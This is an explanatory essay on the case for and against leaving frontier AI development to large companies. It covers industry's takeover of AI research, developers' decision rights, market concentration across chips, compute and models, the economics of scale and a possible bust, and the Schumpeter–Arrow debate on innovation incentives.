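# Entrusting Frontier AI to Large Companies: The Case For and Against

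## What does it mean to entrust frontier AI to companies?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write text and computer code, answer questions, interpret images and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The organisations that train them, called frontier developers, are nearly all companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A fairly small number of executives and directors therefore decide how quickly the technology advances, who may use it and on what terms. The dispute over whether they should make these decisions draws on a much older argument about what large firms are good for and how far anyone ought to rely on them.

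Developers train a model by running a very large body of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, until its outputs improve. This takes compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. Because compute is easier to measure than capability, lawmakers have used it to define where the frontier begins. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A billion machines, each doing a billion operations a second, would need about three years to do that many. The law also singles out "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

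A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Most of those 200 will not be at the frontier in any ordinary sense, which is why the statute requires the department to review the definitions every year.

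The companies in question are corporations, a legal form to which *The Essential Elements of Corporate Law* gives five features: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, delegated management and investor ownership. The corporation itself owns the data centres and models, signs the contracts and answers lawsuits. Shareholders put up money and can sell their shares without disturbing the business, but they do not run it. Managers make the daily decisions, and a board of directors oversees them. Limited liability, as the University of Cagliari's *What Is a Corporation* explains, means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000, even if the company later owes billions.

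The corporate form is very good at raising capital, since a stranger can buy a share of a huge project without understanding it or risking a house on it. Managers may want things that shareholders do not, and much of corporate law deals with that conflict. It deals less well with losses bigger than the whole company, which fall on people other than its owners. This problem rarely arises in most industries, but it is harder to set aside for a technology whose developers must, under the California statute as CounselStack reproduces it, document how they manage "catastrophic risks".

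### How frontier research left the universities

Companies came to lead frontier AI without any legislature deciding that they should. For decades, universities and companies both did AI research, and universities often led. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* reports that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. It also reports that on 20 standard tests, covering tasks such as image recognition and translation, companies, alone or with university partners, held the top score 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time by 2022.

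Brookings attributes the shift to three inputs that companies had and universities lacked. One was data, which large consumer services produce as a by-product. Another was people. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, and their recruitment of university AI faculty rose eightfold from 2006. The last was compute. In 2021 the average industry model for a well-known image-recognition test was 29 times the size of the average academic one, and Canada's national computing platform could meet only about a fifth of academics' demand for AI chips.

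All three depended on money. US federal agencies put about $1.5 billion into AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that large clusters of chips require engineers who know how to run them as well as money, and universities seldom have such staff. One project with access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, still used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model.

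Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Five came from partnerships between companies and universities, two from other bodies and one from academia alone. The research group Epoch AI judges which models are notable, based on whether they advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are highly cited. A different selection would change the percentage somewhat, but only a very different one would put universities ahead again.

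The movement of new AI PhDs into industry may have started to reverse. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford volume, notes that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024 and that the additional graduates went into academia. Universities still lack the hardware, however, and the model counts show no similar change.

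It matters more that companies build the largest machines in AI than it would in many other sciences, because AI has no clear division between basic research at universities and product development at companies. Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, as basic research in 2017, and companies were using it in products almost immediately. *Towards Industrial Convergence (2025)* reports that academia has lost its role as the driving force in AI technology, and it cites studies in which industrial research concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods. Whoever pays for the large training runs has considerable influence over what the field studies next.

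### What the companies decide

A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a question. Along with the compute, frontier developers acquired at least seven:

- what to train, including which abilities to pursue and which to neglect
- how fast to go, which in practice means how much to spend and whether to pause
- which tests suffice before a model counts as safe enough
- when to release it, or whether to keep it for internal use
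- who gets access, at what price and in which countries
- what uses to bar, and how hard to enforce the bar
- where the profits go: to shareholders, to staff, to a charity or into the next model

Other industries do not leave all of these with the producer. A drug company designs its own trials, but it cannot decide for itself that the results are good enough for the drug to go on sale. Frontier developers can mostly decide for themselves whether a model is ready for release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and precautions they intend to apply as their models grow more capable. California has since required large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill summary at CalMatters. The developer still drafts the framework, so it has the first say on which tests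 to include. Analysts at the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch" measure that relies on transparency.

Companies' choices are easiest to observe in how they provide access to their models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI classed 45 as available through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can change the price, filter the requests or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter a copy. The company permanently gives up most of its control over access and use. Even open-weight releases seldom include everything an outsider would need to check how the model was made. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models.

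Entrusting frontier AI to companies means leaving these seven rights with them, though a government could leave them only some. It could let developers choose what to train and keep the profits while an outside body decides which tests suffice. Or it could leave testing to the developers and insist on a say over release. Two people who disagree about "trusting the companies" may have different rights in mind, which probably makes the debate more heated.

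### Three things called concentration

A common complaint about the present arrangement is that AI is too concentrated. This can mean that a market has few firms, that few people control a firm, or that firms hold power over public life. Each of these conditions can occur without the others.

Market dominance, concentrated control within a company, and political power can each exist without the other two. A rural electricity cooperative may be the only supplier in its county, yet its customers elect the board with one vote each, a regulator approves its rates, and it has no particular influence over county politics. The owner of a family restaurant in a big city makes every decision herself, but she has a hundred competitors and no influence over the city council. Several hundred small insurers, each owned by its policyholders, could have political power without a dominant firm or owner if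 their trade association drafted the insurance rules that the legislature passed.

People allege all three at once in AI, so they are easy to confuse. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 19, 12 and 11 of the notable models of 2025, which suggests that several companies are competing at the top but doesn't measure their market shares. Control inside a firm depends on voting rights and board seats, and some founders keep it through super-voting shares, which carry several votes each. On power over public life, Myers West argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a handful of firms shape researchers' careers, decide what counts as leading work and set up their own standards forums, which then become the real centre of the industry's governance. She directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and formerly advised the US Federal Trade Commission. Her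 essay is short and contains more assertion than measurement, but it describes a kind of power that counting competitors would miss.

Looser definitions blur the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes power concentration as AI capabilities coming under the control of fewer actors. An "actor" could be a company, its founder or a state, and the remedies differ. Splitting one developer into three would give customers more choice, but each of the three might still be controlled by a single founder. Rewriting a charter so that the board can overrule the founder would not help customers who have no other supplier. Neither change would stop the firms from jointly drafting the rules that govern them.

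### The claim, and why it is really two claims

The general case for relying on companies predates the current AI boom. Alice Korngold, in Ensia (2014), wrote that only global corporations have the resources, reach and self-interest to build a better world. A commentary in Fortune (2016) announced an age in which Americans would look to executives rather than politicians for change. In *Corporations, not governments, can create a better world* (Fortune, 2022), Alex Veytsel, chief strategy officer of the firm RampRate, called corporations "the likelier agents of change" on climate change, pandemics, hunger and inequality. He did not discuss AI, but his argument extends naturally to it.

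Veytsel backs corporations even though he calls them "greedy sociopaths" and concedes that they have armed despots, sponsored coups and killed people through negligence. He argues that companies need customers, recruits and investors, who increasingly ask for proof of social benefit, while governments are paralysed even when their own existence is threatened. He also thinks corporate wrongs do less damage, since unfair dismissal harms people less than unjust imprisonment. Finally, people can change suppliers, whereas more than 80% of Americans, on his estimate, cannot meaningfully replace their political representatives.

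Believing that large firms can produce revolutionary change is different from believing that they should be trusted to direct it. History and economics can test whether firms have the capacity, but no record of invention settles whether they should have the authority. Someone can believe that only a large drug company could have developed a certain vaccine and still want somebody else to decide whether it is safe to sell. Another person might think large firms are rather sluggish inventors and trust them for exactly that reason, expecting them to move carefully.

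The companies' capacity justifies giving them authority only if the alternatives are worse and either the companies' interests match those of the people affected or somebody can correct the companies when they do not. Veytsel recognizes some of this. His version of the claim does not ask for unconditional trust, because he expects good results only if consumers, investors and employees hold companies to higher standards of accountability.

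His supporting reasons carry over to frontier AI only in part. Customers and staff can put pressure on a company only over what they can see, and the developers of some of the most powerful models no longer disclose the models' size, training data or training time. This pressure also comes only from people who deal with the company. Someone who suffers from an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, may have no purchase to withhold and no job to quit. Changing suppliers is a real safeguard where there are several good ones, so its strength depends on how concentrated the market is. The comparison of harms rests on a past in which companies, by and large, had no prisons or armies of their own, so it is decent evidence about companies of that sort but much weaker evidence about one whose product might give it new means of coercion.

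The point about paralysed governments is the most awkward of the four because it supports the first proposition but weakens the second. If governments cannot act, companies do look like the likelier source of change. But government supervision is one of the main checks that would make it reasonable to trust those companies, and a government that cannot deal with a pandemic or a hostile disinformation campaign is unlikely to do much better at supervising a company with more money and expertise than its regulators.

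## How concentrated is frontier AI, and why?

Customers can discipline a developer by leaving only if they have somewhere else to go. A company that offers frontier AI needs specialised chips, data centres, a trained model and paying users, and the number of serious suppliers differs at each of these layers.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each firm's percentage share of the market, s, square it, and add up the squares:

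HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with market shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% have an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the largest of the four firms has 40% of sales but contributes more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the four-firm market.

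Since 2023 US antitrust agencies have treated a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in their 2010 guidelines. They presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by at least 100. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400. In comments on draft guidelines with the same thresholds, ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics research centre, objects that concentration predicts harm poorly, because a firm with lower costs or a better product also gains share. That is a fair warning about the index, since a high score shows that customers have few suppliers but not whether those suppliers treat them badly.

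### From chips to chatbots

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the whole AI supply chain on this scale, using figures current in July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Releases of frontier models, 2025 | not given | about 490 |
| Use of models on one routing service | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
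| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Three cloud firms can hold 63% of a market and still fall below the 1,800 line. Three firms with 21% each would contribute 3 × 441 = 1,323 points, and the remaining 37% adds very little if many small companies share it. Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of firms that his sources group as "other", so his numbers are too low, though probably not by much.

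He concludes that the public debate about AI monopoly has focused on the least concentrated layer. He is clearly right about chips. Every frontier developer depends, directly or through its suppliers, on one Taiwanese company to package chips, one Dutch company for the machines that print them, and minerals that a single country refines. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. The main danger is that a manufacturer that cannot get an input cannot make the chip. A price increase matters much less, because if an input makes up a tenth of a percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only a tenth of a percent.

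Akimitsu's evidence about the models themselves is weaker. His index of 490 corresponds to about 20 developers of equal size. He calculated it from Epoch AI's list of 164 frontier models for 2025, using each developer's share of the releases, so a small lab's minor update counts as much as the best model of the year. Suppose ten developers release five models each, but only two of them can make a model that reliably handles a large software project. The release index is 1,000, but a customer with such a project has only two suppliers, and for that customer the index is at least 5,000.

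The choice of list matters too. In Stanford's narrower count of notable models, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone contribute nearly 700 points.

Usage should be a better guide than releases, but the available figures come from OpenRouter, a service programmers use to send requests to many companies' models. Its customers are people who shop around, and its data leave out someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone or a bank with a direct contract. Chinese open-weight models account for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have about 91% of the eight firms' AI revenue, which puts the index above 4,100 however the two divide it. Including Google, Microsoft and Meta would lower the index, perhaps by a lot, but their AI revenue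 is hard to separate from their advertising and cloud sales.

So the developer layer can look like a market of 20 firms or of two or three. The smaller count more accurately describes who makes the decisions about the most capable systems.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Compute gives a steadier measure, because chips are physical things that companies buy, house and power. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (The earlier figure matches the three-firm cloud share only by coincidence. Akimitsu's cloud figure measures revenue.)

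Epoch tracks who acquires chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, using financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. It converts each chip into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip, by comparing the two chips' maximum rated 8-bit operations per second. Chips seldom reach their rated speed, and some are much better at one kind of work than another, so two companies with equal totals may differ in how much useful computing they can do. The data also miss some chips. The rise of eight points is large enough to take seriously, but it covers less than two years.

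Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and far more than any other company. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad. By Epoch's estimates, the five largest owners together have 71%, including about 10% for Meta, so no three companies have two-thirds. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, however, said at a December 2025 event that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). He may have been thinking of cloud revenue.

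Hardware ownership is also a poor guide to who builds frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Google and Meta own vast amounts, but they use much of it to rank videos, select advertisements or serve outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers had available in December 2025, whether or not they owned it.

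| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is more reliable than most because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their machines among research, cloud customers and advertising. If these five developers were the whole market, the index would be about 2,200, the same as in a market of four to five equal-sized firms. Including smaller developers would lower it a little.

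The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates the world's working stock at roughly 16 million, or 12 million if new chips take longer to come into service. He concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The rest went to smaller developers, other companies running open-weight models, and systems for uses such as biology, robotics and recommending what to watch.

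That spare capacity may not last. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If the two leading renters started with 20% of the world's compute, and theirs quadrupled each year while the total tripled, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. You offers this as an illustration. He doubts that compute can keep growing so fast unless AI transforms the economy, since spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

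Renting computing capacity makes developers dependent on companies that compete with them. A cloud owner with its own models could in theory refuse to supply a rival, which economists call foreclosure. So far, the cloud owners have preferred to rent to their rivals. Anthropic runs on hardware from Google and Amazon, and in 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity built by xAI, a rival now owned by SpaceX. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its suppliers. Having several suppliers gives a developer some protection against any one of them, though less if they all run short of chips at once.

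### Why the frontier favours large companies

In *Neural Network Effects*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Anton Korinek summarises the standard economic account from his working paper with Jai Vipra. It starts with the fixed cost of developing a model, which is the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Suppose development costs $1 billion and each user costs another $20 a year to serve. To break even in a year, a company with 100 million users needs $30 from each of them, while a company with five million needs $220. The larger company can therefore make money at a price that would put the smaller one out of business.

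Korinek and Vipra were describing the market of October 2024, when a training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars and running the finished model was comparatively cheap. Serving users has since become a major expense. Epoch reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and half for research, and that in 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The fixed cost is therefore a whole research programme, which the company has to fund every year. Larger companies still have an advantage, because a rival that matched OpenAI's research but had a tenth of its users would need 5.5 times as much compute per user.

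General-purpose models benefit from what economists call economies of scope, because one investment supports several products. The same model can edit an article, write software and help with a medical diagnosis. A company that trains a model only for lawyers has to recover the whole cost from lawyers, while a general developer can spread it over customers in many professions. Customers add slightly to this advantage, because their use generates data that can improve the next model and they are slow to switch once they have learned to use one system. Both effects are weaker than the network effect in social media, where people have to be on the same network as their friends.

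Custom chips are practical only for companies with very large and steady demand, because designing a chip is another fixed cost. Google's TPU chips provide nearly four million of its five million H100-equivalents, which makes it much less dependent on Nvidia than its rivals are. TPUs alone make up about a fifth of all the AI compute ever sold. Akimitsu's statement that one firm supplies 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, therefore can't refer to total computing power, and it probably leaves out chips that companies make for themselves. The number of TPUs is also growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google with them, shipped two million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than Epoch thinks OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

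All of this takes capital. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest labs now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, based on its October 2026 stock-market filing. Epoch doubts that a lack of financing will stop Anthropic soon. But Anthropic can borrow and raise money on this scale because it already has customers and a famous model. A newcomer with equally good ideas would have to persuade investors to match those sums before it had either.

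Competition for talent can both concentrate frontier AI and spread it. Few people know how to build frontier systems, and the richest companies can outbid everyone else to hire them. But researchers, unlike chips, can leave to start a competitor. A team of researchers founded Anthropic this way in 2021, and within five years it was renting a rival's data centre.

AI that speeds up AI research could strengthen all the other forces. A developer with the best model can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, so being ahead helps it progress faster. Korinek and Vipra called this an intelligence feedback loop when it was still mostly a conjecture, but companies now plan around it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to "close the loop". Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents,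 valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling about every month. Heavy use does not prove faster progress, and if several companies have similar tools, they may all speed up together. The loop concentrates the market only if the leader keeps its best tools to itself or gets more out of them than others do. In an extreme case, that could produce a runaway lead.

### What keeps rivals close

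Despite the advantages of size, the industry has no single leader. In October 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Over the same period OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92%. They compared this to Bertrand competition, a textbook model in which two firms sell the same product and undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

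Price-cutting has continued in the two years since then. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*, from July 2026, describes six developers with models of very similar quality, no patents to protect any of them, and discounts of up to 75%. It also points out that Google in search and Facebook in social media dominated their markets for years after a period of competition, and that an AI company expecting the same might accept losses now.

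Price competition is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. In the Bertrand model, each firm's revenue covers the cost of serving its customers but none of its research. Firms with large research bills cannot sustain this for long, so some will leave, merge or stop trying to match the best model. A market with six suppliers and low prices may therefore shrink to three suppliers.

Open-weight models put a firmer limit on what the leaders can charge. Any cloud company can offer one, so competition pushes the price close to the cost of running it. A developer of closed models can charge a high price only for work that open-weight models do badly, and the amount of such work depends on how far behind the open-weight models are. Epoch measures this lag by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. In October 2026 the lag on computer-security tasks was six to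 seven months. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

This is a lag in one field, and it could be longer or shorter in others. It also depends on developers continuing to publish. In a Brookings piece that PYMNTS summarised, Wheeler argues that the big technology firms tend to be open while they grow and to close their systems once they dominate. If that happened, models already released would remain available, but they would be old within a year or so.

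The lead changes often. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was probably overtaking OpenAI in revenue. By the autumn, according to Mowshowitz, it had been through a period when customers disliked several of its models and admired OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that by mid-November Epoch's staff were already testing successors, Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI. Because the same two companies appear each time, these changes are good evidence that each is under pressure from the other, but weak evidence that a third or fourth company could replace either of them.

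### Lasting dominance or thin margins

In December 2025, the economist Noah Smith wondered whether AI might become a very important business with small profits, like solar panels or airlines. The economist Jason Furman had written that the leading edge of AI was becoming fiercely competitive, while many other industries had consolidated. By April 2026, in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, Smith had moved considerably toward the opposite view. Businesses had proved willing to pay a great deal for AI agents that write software. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate the business, while Meta and xAI had fallen behind.

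Smith's more original point is about fields in which customers use AI against each other. If hackers have a better model than the bank they are attacking, the bank may lose everything it was trying to protect. Attackers and defenders therefore both have to buy the best model available, almost regardless of price. He expects the same in share trading, litigation, fraud prevention and advertising. A six-month lag is long enough to lose in such fields, though it would hardly matter to someone who wants help with a letter and will accept last year's model if it is cheap.

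The argument explains why buyers would pay a lot for the best model, but not why they would have to pay it to one company. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that are about equally good at defending a bank, competition between them lowers the price, even though the bank would have paid far more. Smith's conclusion therefore requires a persistent gap between the top one or two developers and the next. He does not include Google in his list of also-rans. He calls it a fast follower, and Epoch places it close to OpenAI in compute.

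Anthropic's accounts give some evidence for each side. Revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which quotes the company's figures. About $72 billion of the reported $80.7 billion net loss was an accounting effect, caused by changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's own worth rose. In its ordinary business, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8% of revenue, and Mowshowitz gives an adjusted margin of 11% for the third quarter.

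Margins of 8% and 11% are respectable but far below what a monopolist would expect. But the company reached them while multiplying its research spending, and a firm that spends most of its gross profit on the next model will show a small margin however much it earns on the current one. For now, the accounts are compatible with the company either having monopoly power or lacking it. They would show which is true if growth slowed and research spending levelled off.

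*Of Miracles and Moats*, from the investor newsletter Not Boring, argues that oversupply could keep margins thin. The more useful a technology is, the more investment it attracts, until there is too much capacity and prices collapse, as happened with airlines and internet access. In one future it sketches, competition slows Anthropic's growth just enough that the company can't meet the compute commitments it made in good times and has to sell itself to Amazon or Apple.

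Smith and his opponents disagree about profit, but the number of companies could be about the same whichever side is right. American airlines spent decades going bankrupt and merging, and four large carriers now dominate the domestic market. An AI industry with poor margins might likewise have few firms, because poor margins keep newcomers out and push weak incumbents into mergers. High profits would attract challengers, but they would need tens of billions of dollars to get started. Smith's deeper worry, that a small number of people could end up with most of the purchasing power, depends on large profits, but a few companies could control how fast the technology advances and who may use it even if profits were small.

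### Who would survive a bust

By the autumn of 2026, investors interested in Anthropic had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). In November, Krugman noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27% from their peak and that insuring AI companies' bonds against default had become much more expensive. He did not claim to know whether the bust had begun.

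Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, bankers reorganised many bankrupt railroads into a few large systems. The AI and railroad booms are comparable in scale. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Railroad building took 2.24% a year between 1870 and 1890.

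Wheeler is right about AI only if a bust would hurt smaller firms more than large ones, and there is a good case that it would. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have income from other businesses, and AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that they can absorb years of losses and gain from cloud demand whichever developer succeeds. An independent developer has only its models to rely on. Anthropic, for example, would need almost twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate to cover its compute commitments. The payments are spread over several years, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand, so it could survive a bad year or two, but a developer with similar ambitions and less cash could not.

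The large firms are more exposed than the railroad story suggests. Epoch notes that capital spending now consumes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. The hyperscalers also own parts of the companies that rent from them. Sharma (2026) reports in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in one quarter, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, booked about $28.7 billion in similar gains. Money the cloud firms invest in a developer comes back to them as rent, which they count as revenue. If the developer fails, they lose both the investment and the customer. That would leave them with less money to buy rivals just when rivals were cheap.

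Wheeler also assumes that a failed company leaves assets worth absorbing. Railway track laid in 1870 was still useful in 1890. AI chips lose their value faster, since Epoch estimates that new ones have historically offered about 30% more computing for the money each year. A model that led the field in spring may also be second-rate by winter. The more durable assets are data-centre sites with an electricity supply, customer contracts, and researchers, if they stay.

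An AI bust might help newcomers by leaving behind cheap second-hand compute, as some earlier busts left infrastructure that others used. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this is unlikely to happen again. The conditions that spread the benefits widely in past cycles are missing, it argues, partly because the owners of AI infrastructure are well placed to extract money from the developers who depend on it. The one exception it gives is open-weight models, which could outlive the companies that made them and which later developers could build on, if regulation permits.

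Wheeler's prediction is therefore most convincing for data centres, where five companies already own most of the compute and could take over more without learning a new business. It is less certain for models, because published weights cannot be bought up and withdrawn. Independent developers fall in between. Their most likely rescuers are the cloud companies that already supply them and own shares in them, and regulators would find such a rescue hard to refuse because the developer might otherwise close.

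## Do large firms have more reason to innovate than small ones?

A company can be rich enough to pay for frontier research and still have little reason to do it, so the economic case for relying on large firms has to show that they have both the funds and the incentive. Economists have debated the incentive since the 1940s, and much of their disagreement is about whether the firm expects someone else to innovate first.

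### Schumpeter's case for big business

In the textbook ideal of competition, many small firms sell the same product at cost. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that this ideal leaves out most of what drives progress. In a passage reproduced in *Creative Destruction*, he wrote that the competition that matters comes from new products, technologies and kinds of organisation, which threaten a firm's existence and not just its margins.

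*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) identifies two mechanisms in Schumpeter's argument. First, a firm that sells at cost has no spare income for research and may struggle to borrow. Second, if rivals copy a new product immediately, its price falls to cost and the inventor never recovers the cost of the research. Market power, at least for a while, solves both problems. As evidence for the first mechanism, the paper cites a 2020 study of US cartels, which found more innovation while the cartels operated than after prosecutors broke them up, apparently because the members had more money to spend.

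Schumpeter also thought that a few enormous profits kept many more people trying, in the hope of similar success. In the prosperous 1920s, he noted, about half of American corporations made a loss, no profit, or a profit too small to have justified the effort had they foreseen it.

Schumpeter was more careful than some of his admirers. He conceded that an economy made up only of cartels might block all progress, and he said his argument was against breaking up big firms indiscriminately, not against state regulation.

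Thirty years earlier, in *The Theory of Economic Development*, Schumpeter had written that new firms usually brought in new methods, and that stagecoach owners were not generally the people who built the railways. In later writing quoted in Essential Scholars (2022), he described innovation as moving inside existing large companies, where specialists produced it routinely. Many economists concluded that he had changed his mind. Langlois (2026) disagrees and argues that Schumpeter thought capitalism had changed, because he had already predicted in the revised edition of the earlier book that the individual entrepreneur would matter less as more of business became calculable.

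Langlois also thinks the prediction was wrong, because somebody still has to guess what customers may want and which technologies might combine in a new way, and no amount of scientific knowledge can replace that guess with a calculation. If he is right, a large research department is less of an advantage than Schumpeter came to believe.

### Arrow's reply

Twenty years after Schumpeter's book, Kenneth Arrow asked in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) how much the same invention would be worth to a monopolist and to an inventor in a competitive industry.

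Suppose customers buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q, each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention would cut that to 40. A monopolist with unit cost c makes the most profit by selling (100 − c)/2 units. At a cost of 60, it sells 20 units at a price of 80 and earns 20 × 20 = 400. At a cost of 40, it sells 30 units at 70 and earns 30 × 30 = 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it.

In a competitive industry the price starts at 60, customers buy 40 units and nobody makes a profit. An inventor with the cheaper method would like to charge 70, but can't charge more than 60 because the old producers are still willing to sell at that price. The inventor can supply all 40 units at a margin of 20, or license the method to the old producers for a royalty of 20 a unit. Either way the inventor earns 800.

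Society could gain more than either the monopolist or the competitive inventor. If the price fell to the new cost of 40, customers would save 800 on the 40 units they already buy (20 on each) and gain another 200 from buying 20 more, for a total of 1,000. So if the research costs 600, the competitive inventor will pay for it and the monopolist won't. If it costs 900, neither will, although the benefit to society would exceed the cost.

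The monopolist ends up with the larger profit, 900 against 800, but has the weaker incentive because 400 of the 900 replaces what it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect. Schumpeter had answered a similar complaint, that big firms suppress inventions to protect the value of their old factories, by arguing that a sensible manager ignores money already spent and compares future incomes. Arrow's monopolist also compares future incomes. It would adopt the new method if it were free, but it will pay less for it because it would earn 400 even without the invention.

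How much this matters depends on the size of the invention.

| New unit cost | Worth to monopolist | Worth to competitive inventor | Ratio | Possible gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 40 | 1.98 | 40.5 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 1.60 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.25 | 3,250 |

For a tiny improvement, the competitive inventor's incentive is almost twice the monopolist's, but for a radical one it is only a quarter larger. At a cost of 10, the inventor charges 55, which is below the old producers' cost, so those producers no longer limit the price. The replacement effect therefore better explains why monopolists neglect small improvements than why they would pass up radical ones.

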